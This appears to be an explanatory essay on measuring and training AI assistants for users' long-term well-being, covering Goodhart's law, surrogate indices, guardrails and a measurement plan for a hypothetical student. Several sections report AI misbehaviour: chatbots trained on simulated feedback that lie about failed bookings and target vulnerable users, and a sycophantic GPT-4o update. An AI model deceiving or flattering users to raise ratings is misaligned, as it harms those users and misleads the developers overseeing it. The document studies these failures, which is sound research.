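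There is some evidence that AI can relieve loneliness. *AI companions reduce loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) seems to conflict with the finding that people felt less lonely without AI, but both could be true. A companion might comfort someone who has nobody to talk to that evening, while a general assistant might gradually replace the small requests that used to bring people together. Loneliness could also fall during each chat but rise over the year. Later in 2026, Zhang et al. reported that long-term use of AI companions predicts lower well-being, which they attributed to users spending less time with other people, though such a prediction doesn't establish cause.

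Chatbots designed for therapy may do more good than general assistants. Luettgau and colleagues describe active research on AI tools for depression and anxiety, but no consensus on how well they work in the long term. Their own results, and those of Kirk and colleagues, come from general-purpose models used by people from the general population. Many of these people began with little depression or anxiety, so even a good chatbot could not have improved their scores much.

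None of these trials tested the kind of help Ruth values most. Participants answered questions about mood, loneliness and mental health, but nobody checked whether they passed an exam, found a better job or had an illness diagnosed early. Most of the benefit of passing her exam would come too late to show up in a questionnaire next month. To measure it, a developer could offer study help to a random group of students, record how much they like it, and compare their exam results and friendships a year later with those of students who weren't offered it. The trial would also show whether the students who liked the help most in the first week were the ones who benefited.

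## What happens when an AI is trained on the user's answers

Psychologists designed most well-being questionnaires for research, where nobody gains much from a higher score. But when a developer trains an assistant to raise a user's scores, the assistant is rewarded for higher scores, so answers that tracked the user's well-being fairly well before the training may track it badly afterwards.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

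In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes a better-known version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

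In the regressional kind of Goodhart's law, anyone who picks the highest score also tends to pick one that error has pushed up. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

In the extremal kind, strong selection leads to conditions where the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds. For example, a little encouragement may be correlated with better studying, but we can infer almost nothing from that about an assistant that praises every line Ruth writes.

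In the causal kind, someone acts on the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen with answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, but training a model to write longer answers won't make them more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who raises test scores by changing them.

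In the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, an agent with different goals exploits the measure. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. Training an assistant on the user's answers gives it a similar incentive to raise the score without helping the user, and a capable assistant may do so in ways its developer never considered. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models of 2022 too weak for such strategies.

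### When the error is only noise

Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of an assistant on Ruth. The versions' true values to her follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each version's score is its true value plus an independent random error with the same standard deviation, so half the variance of the scores is error. These scores are about as noisy as a single momentary report of positive feelings among the Spanish students.

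The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The developer picks the version with the highest score:

expected score of the winner = 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5

expected true value of the winner = 3.5 × ½ ≈ 1.8

The second line follows because, on average, half of any score's distance from the mean is error. A developer who expects a benefit of 3.5 will be disappointed, but Ruth still does far better than she would with a version chosen at random, whose average benefit is 0. Even a developer who could see the true values would get a benefit of only 2.5.

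*Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest kind of Goodhart's law to deal with. If the developer knows how much of the variance is error, they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the correct discount, which here means halving every score. Asking Ruth more often also helps, because random errors cancel out.

### Why rare, huge errors are worse

If errors follow a bell curve, very large ones almost never happen, so a high score most likely comes from a fairly good version with a fairly lucky error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, extreme ones are more common, and a very high score may come almost entirely from one huge error. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* shows that if the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true values, selecting for extremely high scores doesn't improve the true value.

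Suppose, for example, that one version in 50 also gets a freak error of at least 10 points, and that half of these errors exceed 20 points, a quarter exceed 40, and so on.

| Versions tested | True value of the winner, ordinary errors only | True value of the winner, with freak errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

A set of 10 versions usually contains no freak errors, but a set of 1,000 contains about 20, and the version with the largest error wins regardless of its value to Ruth. Testing more versions therefore makes the choice worse, even though the winning score keeps rising.

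The same rise and fall can occur with very few possible outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates an exact example with five, one of which the proxy greatly overrates. As selection gets stronger, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls toward 0.10.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for measures whose errors have very heavy tails. If such a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting fewer than the top 49 percent of options may be counterproductive. Safely selecting only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of about 0.99995, far higher than any well-being questionnaire achieves.

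Ruth's ratings have an advantage over hours of use and numbers of messages because they are capped at 10. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that a bounded reward prevents the worst outcome. The method of optimization also matters. Developers often add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, but with heavy-tailed errors, a model can get a very high score from rare outliers while incurring little penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that picking the best of several answers avoids this severe failure when the tails are moderately heavy, but the result doesn't cover errors as extreme as the ones in the table.

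Most of these calculations assume that the errors are independent of the true values, which is doubtful for well-being. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. In one of its cases, large errors are most common where the true value is low, and strong selection drives the true value to its minimum. Something similar could happen if the users in the worst trouble are also the most grateful for a sympathetic reply.

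A more accurate measure can lead to worse choices. A discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* describes a measure that scores excellent and terrible options perfectly but makes large errors on ordinary ones. Strong selection then picks ordinary options whose errors happen to raise their scores. With a measure that was equally noisy for all options, stronger selection would have led to better and better ones.

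### When the system can influence the answer

Noise doesn't respond to training, but Ruth's answers do. Suppose an assistant has one unit of effort to divide between helping her (a) and improving her answer in ways that don't help (b), so that a + b = 1. Both have diminishing returns:

benefit to Ruth = 2√a

score = 2√a + 3√b

If the assistant puts all its effort into helping, the benefit and the score are both 2.0. But at that point the first bit of effort spent on her answer raises the score a great deal, while the last bit spent on helping adds little. The score is highest when moving effort either way no longer raises it:

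1/√a = 1.5/√b, so b = 2.25a and a = 1/3.25 ≈ 0.31

The best-scoring assistant therefore puts 31 percent of its effort into helping. Its score is 3.6, but the benefit to Ruth is 2√0.31, or 1.1 of a possible 2.0. The developer sees the score rise by 80 percent, while the benefit falls by 45 percent.

The result depends on how easily the assistant can influence the answer, which is the 3 in the formula for the score:

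| Strength of influence | Effort spent on helping | Score | Benefit to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 80% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 31% | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 10% | 6.3 | 0.6 |

An assistant probably has little influence on Ruth's judgment when she can check the result, such as when she marks a practice paper against the official answers. It may have a strong influence when she asks whether she was right in a quarrel with a friend. The same training could therefore make the assistant better at tutoring but worse at discussing personal problems.

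Averaging a user's repeated answers reduces noise, but it doesn't remove the assistant's influence on them. If the assistant has raised Ruth's opinion of it, asking her ten times will produce ten inflated answers. Halving every score won't fix the problem either, because the assistant has already moved its effort away from helping her.

The model assumes that effort spent on the answer is wasted but harmless, which favors the assistant. Suppose each unit of that effort also lowers Ruth's well-being by 2 points, perhaps because flattery makes her overconfident. The 69 percent of effort that goes into her answer then does 1.4 points of harm, more than the 1.1 points she gains. She would be better off without the assistant, though its score would still be 3.6.

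### How each signal can rise without a better life

The routes differ from signal to signal because each signal leaves out something different.

| Signal | How the score can rise | What the score misses |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in the moment | The questions come at pleasant times | How the user feels during the rest of the day |
| Remembered experience | Episodes end pleasantly | How long the bad parts lasted |
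| Life satisfaction | The user lowers her standards | Whether her life has changed |
| Flourishing profile | Effort moves to the parts of life with a question | Parts of life without one |
| Stated regret or endorsement | The user becomes convinced that her choice was right | Whether another choice would have been better |

If an assistant can choose when to ask users how they feel, and training rewards it for positive answers, it may learn, without anyone intending it, to ask mostly after cheerful chats because asking then earns more reward.

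Several of these routes are hard to distinguish from real help. A pleasant ending has some value in itself, and lower standards may be good for a person who can't change her situation. But training rewards a higher score whether or not the user was helped. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple system whose recommendations change what the user prefers, and found that pushing the measure further could harm the goal. A test on old data would not have revealed this, because the preferences in old data don't react to the system. Response shift creates the same problem for an assistant that changes how Ruth judges her life.

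The flourishing profile may put more pressure on whatever it omits, even though it looks safer because it covers more of life. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* summarizes a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which a system has a limited budget to spend on several things people value. If its instructions mention only some of them, it sacrifices the rest. The commenter objects that the model rules out improvements that benefit everything at once. For instance, Ruth could study and make friends in the same study group. The objection is weaker when the parts of life compete for the same evening.

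Combining several signals makes it harder for an AI to raise the total through behavior that raises only one of them. It helps less when one behavior raises them all. For example, flattery could improve Ruth's mood, leave her with a pleasant memory of the conversation, make her more satisfied with herself and persuade her that she chose well.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of what such training can do in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small open model, which had already had safety training, to get more positive and less negative feedback. Language models simulated the users and supplied the ratings.

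In one setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and users gave it bad ratings if it mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and rated it highly if it agreed. It learned to encourage them, although it had behaved almost perfectly before the training.

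Most real users wouldn't reward a therapist for that, so the team also ran the training with only 2 percent of users rewarding it. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from clues in the conversation and encourage them, while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. In terms of the model above, its influence was weak with most users and strong with a few. A good average rating could therefore hide serious harm to a few users.

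The harm was also difficult to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often scored no worse than the original. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking. Some chatbots were also told to write out their reasoning, in which they almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

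The users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them exploitable. They concede that one of the four settings, in which users enjoyed the harmful things the chatbot encouraged them to try, was unrealistic. So the study provides good evidence that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of vulnerable users, but no evidence about how large that group is. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues included real people, and a chatbot trained on simulated customers misled them too.

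### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A milder failure occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. The update added another, based on the thumbs up and thumbs down that users give in ChatGPT. This signal is useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

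OpenAI's checks before release failed. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions. It was therefore judging the model by much the same signal it had used in training, so it was bound to miss errors that the training and the test shared.

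OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's update is the clearest case of a deployed assistant going wrong after its developer gave more weight to users' approval. We can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the update also changed the model's memory and added newer data, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The company also didn't publish any measurement of whether users' lives got worse during the few days the update was in use.

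### What flattery does to a user's judgement

The problem extends beyond one update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. One test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided against the poster, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

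Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a flattering version that endorsed what they had done, and half got one that didn't. The table shows the effect of the flattering version on scales from 1 to 7.

| Answer after the conversation | Effect of the flattering version |
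|---|---|
| I was in the right | +1.03 |
| I am willing to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| The responses were of high quality | +0.46 |
| I would use this chatbot again | +0.61 |

The last two rows are what a developer normally sees, and they favor the flattering version. The first row suggests that asking about regret later might not correct the mistake. Someone who has become surer she was right has less reason to regret what she did or asking the chatbot, and if the friendship then ends, she may blame the friend.

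In a separate experiment, people read the same reply labeled as coming from either a person or an AI. They trusted it less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much. Participants often called the flattering chatbots "objective" or "fair". Warning users that they are talking to an AI would therefore probably not help much.

The researchers compared an endorsing chatbot with a critical one and had no neutral version, so part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. In the experiment with real conflicts, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. The main results are about intentions after one conversation. Among participants who wrote a letter to the other person, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault after talking to the critical version, compared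 with 50 percent after the endorsing one, but nobody followed the relationships afterwards.

### Benefits now and costs later

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) at Google argue that flattery is one example of a wider problem. The paper reviews other studies and reports no experiment of its own. It divides well-being into thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency, and finds a similar pattern in each. The benefits of AI, such as quick answers or comfort, tend to come at once and affect ratings, while many of the possible costs build up slowly and don't affect ratings.

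If Denton and colleagues are right, immediate ratings are biased toward behavior that helps early and harms later, and training on those ratings would produce more of it. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose when they started using AI, while their expertise gradually eroded.

The argument is better at explaining what short-term ratings can't detect than at predicting harm. Much of the evidence is recent, and some of the harms to society are speculative. Sustained use can also have benefits that appear later, and some people described in the paper felt more confident in a difficult conversation after practicing it with an AI. Denton and colleagues accept that training isn't the only cause of the risks they describe. The trials that followed users for weeks mostly found small positive or negative effects, but they were too short to rule out effects that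 develop slowly.

### Which failures have happened in real products

Flattery is the best-documented failure in deployed assistants, because both the update OpenAI withdrew and the 11 models tested were real products. Sharma and colleagues also documented users' approval of harmful conversations in their study of Claude. It is less certain how much of this behavior comes from training on approval, since outsiders can't retrain these models without that training.

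The most serious reports are press accounts, described by Anderson and colleagues, of people who talked to a chatbot for days while their sleep, eating and grip on reality deteriorated. In one case, the user repeatedly asked for a sanity check and the chatbot kept building on the same story. These reports are also the hardest to interpret, because they show that such conversations happen but not how often, or whether the person would have become ill anyway.

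According to Denton and colleagues, early recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, were built to increase clicks, views and likes. These often diverged from users' longer-term interests. Many platforms then turned to "long-term value", but mostly measured it by whether people kept coming back. Return visits can also diverge from users' interests, so measuring over a longer period may not help much.

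So far, only simulations have shown that a chatbot trained on feedback can learn to single out the 2 percent of users it can exploit, or to steer people away from a task it can't complete. The prediction that heavy-tailed errors lead to catastrophic failure is mainly mathematical, and whether it holds in practice depends on how the errors in real feedback are distributed. The idea that an AI might exploit timing, endings, lowered standards and unmeasured parts of life is a prediction based on how people answer questions. None of these studies trained an assistant on sampled feelings, life satisfaction or a flourishing profile.

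## Whether to optimize these measures, use them as limits, or only monitor them

A developer with decent measures of well-being still has to decide how to use them. They can train the assistant to raise the scores, or train it on something else and reject any version that lowers them. They can keep the measures out of training and use them only to check the results, or let each user pick a measure and see how it changes.

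### Training on delayed outcomes

Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer at least one widely available mode that they train and evaluate for long-term well-being. Users would opt in, and the ordinary assistant would remain for tasks like coding. In the new mode, users would choose between a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues argue that we trust mentors and therapists partly because they will tell us things we don't want to hear, and that training an assistant on approval discourages it from doing the same.

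The paper describes three training methods. The one that needs the fewest resources scores each answer for behavior that psychologists link to well-being, such as asking how a friend might see the quarrel, or comforting the user without agreeing that she was right. The feedback is immediate, but someone has to show that these behaviors improve people's lives. Otherwise the assistant may learn to score well without helping the user, for example by ending every answer with a question about the friend.

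A more expensive method trains a second model to predict, partway through a conversation, how it will turn out. Suppose the outcome is 1 if Ruth is glad of the conversation a month later and 0 if she isn't. The model predicts 0.5 at the start, then 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7 after the assistant's three answers. Each answer earns the change in the prediction, and Ruth's eventual verdict, which is 1, supplies the last step:

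0.1 − 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.5 = 1 − 0.5

The total is always the outcome minus the starting prediction, and the assistant's answers can't affect that prediction. The training therefore favors the same behavior as the outcome alone would, but it also suggests that the second answer was a mistake. This no longer holds if the developer treats the 0.7 as the result instead of waiting for Ruth's verdict, because the assistant can then earn reward by making the predictor overestimate her verdict.

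The most resource-intensive method is to compare whole conversations and favor those that end in less regret or more clarity. This avoids having to work out which answer made the difference, but it requires collecting the outcomes. Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes instead of waiting for them, which is easier to do for a television purchase than for a friendship.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, also want AI to both avoid harm and support flourishing. They warn against optimizing any single proxy, such as happiness or productivity, because good lives can include struggle and even suffering. They call for long-term studies of whether an assistant helps people grow or makes them dependent. Because such studies are slow, the paper suggests early signs of later flourishing, including a greater sense of competence and the ability to do a task alone after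 doing it with help.

The second sign is safer to train on because Anthropic's survey suggested that people can hand a skill over to AI and still feel just as capable.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Economists use early signs more formally by building a surrogate index, which predicts a late outcome from several early ones. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines two data sets. One follows people long enough to show how early outcomes relate to the late one. The other comes from an experiment that has measured only the early outcomes.

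Suppose a developer wants to know how ending chats after half an hour affects students' relationship scores a year later. In older data, each extra evening a week with friends predicts a score 0.6 points higher after a year, and each extra point of satisfaction with friends predicts 0.3 more. In a one-month experiment, short chats add half an evening a week and 0.4 points of satisfaction:

predicted effect after a year = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.42 points

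This is correct only under three assumptions. First, the groups in the experiment must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. Second, short chats must affect later friendships only through the early outcomes. If long chats also make students less patient with their friends, the index will not reflect that. Third, the early outcomes must predict the late one equally well in both sets of data, which is doubtful if the older data come from students who had no assistant to talk to.

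Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the program's effect over nine years, with standard errors 35 percent smaller than those from waiting for the full nine years of data. But job training may be an easy case, because the early measure and the long-term outcome are both employment.

Online platforms have more experience with this problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms. Most of the experts thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 95 percent of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

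The exceptions are more relevant to AI assistants, since they often involve the quality of content. When Facebook turned off ranking rules that included penalties for clickbait, the affected users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Flattery could easily increase use at first and reduce it later in the same way. The platforms were also mostly predicting business outcomes such as return visits, so their success is weak evidence that well-being can be predicted.

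A surrogate index is much riskier as a training target than as a forecast. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform that finds activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then sends users a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts later activity as it did before. An assistant trained to raise the friendship index could similarly do so by persuading students that they are satisfied with their friends.

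### Forbidding declines

A developer can avoid some of this by optimizing something else, such as correct and useful answers, and treating well-being as a limit. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes such a rule at Spotify. A product change must improve at least one "success metric", and no "guardrail metric" may fall by more than a set margin. For example, a change meant to increase music listening must not reduce podcast listening by more than the set margin.

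Suppose an AI developer won't release a version that lowers users' relationship scores by 0.1 points or more out of 10. Under Spotify's rule, the developer has to show that any fall is smaller than 0.1 points. Failing to detect a fall isn't enough, because a small, noisy experiment could miss a real one. If the scores vary as much as life satisfaction did in the Australian survey, a harmless version would need about 2,900 users in each group for an 80 percent chance of passing.

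If a harmless version has an 80 percent chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it will pass all five only 33 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent requires a pass rate of about 96 percent on each guardrail, which takes about 5,300 users per group. Noise therefore mainly blocks harmless versions, while a version that breaches any limit still has at most a 5 percent chance of passing.

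Small declines can still add up. Ten updates that each lower the score by 0.09 points would all be within the limit, but together they would lower it by 0.9 points. The developer can catch this by keeping a random group of users on an old version for a year. This also helps detect slow harms, which no two-week test can rule out.

A strict limit can also block something worthwhile. Ruth's average feelings fell mostly because she was studying more, and a rule against lowering her momentary feelings might have ruled out the study help. *AgentX* (2026), which describes AI agents that run experiments on a recommender system, has a more flexible rule. A severe decline blocks a change, a person reviews a moderate decline, and some measures are only monitored.

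Limits work better as a test before release than as part of training. If the assistant loses reward whenever the score drops below the limit, it has an incentive to keep the score up by any means, including flattery.

### Keeping the measures out of training

The case for using well-being measures only to evaluate an assistant is that they stay informative if nothing is trained to raise them. Anderson and colleagues would start this way, using follow-up questions asked days or weeks later for evaluation and training on the answers only after validating them. The Hume Initiative recommends continuously monitoring randomly chosen users, with larger samples for riskier and more popular products. It also recommends discontinuing products whose benefits don't substantially outweigh their harms.

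Anderson and colleagues object to relying on product features while the underlying training still rewards approval, because the two will keep working against each other. The same objection applies to monitoring alone, since an evaluation can show that an assistant is harming people without training it to do better. A developer can respond to a bad result by changing the training, as OpenAI did after the flattering update. But millions of people may have used the assistant for a year before a yearly survey reveals a problem.

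### Letting users choose

The Knight-Georgetown Institute considers the preferences people state through settings and controls the best evidence of what they value long term. If Ruth picks exam preparation and time with friends as her goals, nobody else has to decide how much each part of her life matters.

The institute also notes that only a fraction of users adopt such controls, so most people will get the default settings. It suggests using the preferences that some users state to predict everyone else's, but people who change their settings may have unusual preferences.

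If Ruth can see her own results, they should include a margin of error, because her average of 5.4 from 20 ratings in a week could easily be off by 0.9. Seeing a low friendship score might prompt her to call a friend, or to give a more reassuring answer next time. The assistant could also influence which measure she chooses, so she should make that choice on a separate page.

### Privacy and paternalism

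Training on whole conversations and their outcomes requires the most sensitive data, because the developer has to connect what a user said in private with how that user's life went months later. For limits and evaluations, group averages are usually enough. If users monitor themselves, their answers to questions about well-being can stay on their phones.

Anderson and colleagues reply that follow-ups should be voluntary, collect as little data as possible and protect privacy. They add that companies already train on engagement, which also affects people's lives in ways nobody audits. This is a good reason to collect some data, but voluntary samples can be badly skewed. People the assistant has harmed may have stopped using it, and those in the worst trouble may not answer.

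The paternalism objection is that a company should not decide what is good for Ruth. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorize an assistant to hold them to their own goals, from goals that others impose. For instance, Ruth could ask the assistant on Monday to remind her on Friday that she wanted to see friends. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes giving assistants duties like those of a lawyer or doctor. The company could still seek engagement, but only where it served the user's interests, and the assistant would advise the user without acting as a moral authority.

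Consent doesn't settle every case. If Ruth says on Friday that she has changed her mind, the assistant has to decide whether her earlier or her present wish is the real one. Following her present wish is probably right for an evening chat, since a mistake would do little harm. Anderson and colleagues also concede that defaults and labels can steer people even when a mode is optional. Limits involve value judgements too, because somebody has to decide which declines are unacceptable. But a limit on relationship scores leaves Ruth free to neglect her friends, while an assistant trained to raise those scores may keep pressing her to see them.

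### Safeguards and their gaps

A developer who trains on some well-being measures can withhold others as a check. If the trained scores rise while the withheld ones fall, the assistant has probably learned to influence the answers. This check fails if flattery raises both, or if the developer keeps trying new versions until one passes. If each harmful version has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 will pass is 64 percent. The developer therefore needs fresh users for each test and a limit on the number of attempts.

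People evaluate a computer less politely when the questions come from a different source. In *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass (1999) had 30 people do a task with a computer and then evaluate it. Those who answered on the same computer were more positive than those who answered on paper or on an identical computer. A second study of 30 people found the same effect with computers that used voices.

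Training slides from HCAHPS (2026), the national survey of American hospital patients, describe a system for questioning patients independently of the hospital. Approved outside firms conduct 99.98 percent of the surveys, with randomly chosen patients. Hospitals mustn't try to influence the answers, and staff mustn't learn which of their patients responded. An AI developer could adopt all of these rules. However, the survey needs 300 responses per hospital to reach a reliability of 0.80, and its organizers don't endorse using it to compare individual staff members. A similar survey of AI users would be even less suitable for judging single conversations.

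An outside interviewer also can't undo persuasion. If the assistant has convinced Ruth that a quarrel was her friend's fault, she will sincerely tell the interviewer the same thing.

Random timing stops an assistant from asking only after cheerful chats. Follow-ups should be randomly timed too, because if the regret question always comes on day 7, the assistant can learn to be especially charming on day 6. Random timing doesn't help if the assistant has permanently lowered Ruth's standards, since her answers will be too favorable whenever she gives them.

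The developer can also optimize less, by training briefly or choosing among 10 versions instead of 1,000. This makes it less likely that an unusual measurement error decides the result. It protects less well against flattery, because an assistant often learns the easiest ways to influence users' answers first.

Requiring several signals to agree works well when their errors are independent. If a harmful version has a 5 percent chance of passing each of three tests, it will pass all three about once in 8,000 attempts. If the same error affects all three tests, the version will pass them about once in 20. The developer should combine signals with different weaknesses, such as a rating, a count of evenings with friends and a practice paper marked against official answers. Good versions will also fail more often when more signals must agree, as they do with multiple guardrails.

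### A measurement plan for Ruth

Before Ruth starts using the assistant, she does a practice paper, completes a week of sampling and fills in a flourishing profile. She also writes down what she wants, which is to score 70 percent on practice papers and see friends at least once a week. Because her standards may change, she notes whether she would want to become someone who doesn't miss her friends. After that, she follows this schedule:

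| What Ruth records | When | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a new practice paper, without the assistant | Every two weeks | Optimize: the assistant adapts its teaching to raise the score |
| Number of times she saw friends | Weekly | Limit: at least one, which Ruth can change |
| Feelings in the moment, and what she was doing | Four random prompts a day, one week a month | Monitor |
| Life satisfaction, then satisfaction with studies, friends and health, then how she remembers the month | Monthly | Monitor |
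| Whether she is glad of one study session and one evening chat, both chosen at random | After a random delay of one to four weeks | Monitor |
| PERMA-Profiler | Every three months | Monitor |

Apart from the practice papers, this takes Ruth about 17 minutes a month. A separate survey service asks the questions and stores her answers, which she can see or delete at any time. The assistant receives only her practice results and the number of times she saw friends. The developer receives averages for large groups of users.

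Ruth's score on practice papers is the only measure the assistant tries to improve, because she wants to pass and the papers are marked against official answers. The assistant mustn't see a paper before she takes it, or it could coach her on those exact questions.

In the month described earlier, Ruth would have scored 85 percent, so there would have been no reason to change the study help. Her average feelings would have fallen too little to count as a reliable change, and the activity records would have shown that she was mostly studying when she felt worst. But she saw friends only every other week, which would have breached her limit within two weeks, long before a questionnaire could reliably detect a change.

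The assistant would then remind her of the limit once and offer to end the evening chats after half an hour. She could accept, refuse, or suspend the limit until after the exam. If she wasn't sure whether the chats were the problem, she could start the eight-week trial comparing short chats with unlimited ones, and add time with friends as an outcome.

Ruth's exam result will come too late to change how the assistant taught her. But with results from a few thousand students, the developer could check whether better practice scores led to better exam results. A year later, the developer could compare these students with others who had been randomly assigned to an older version, to see whether they had kept their friends.
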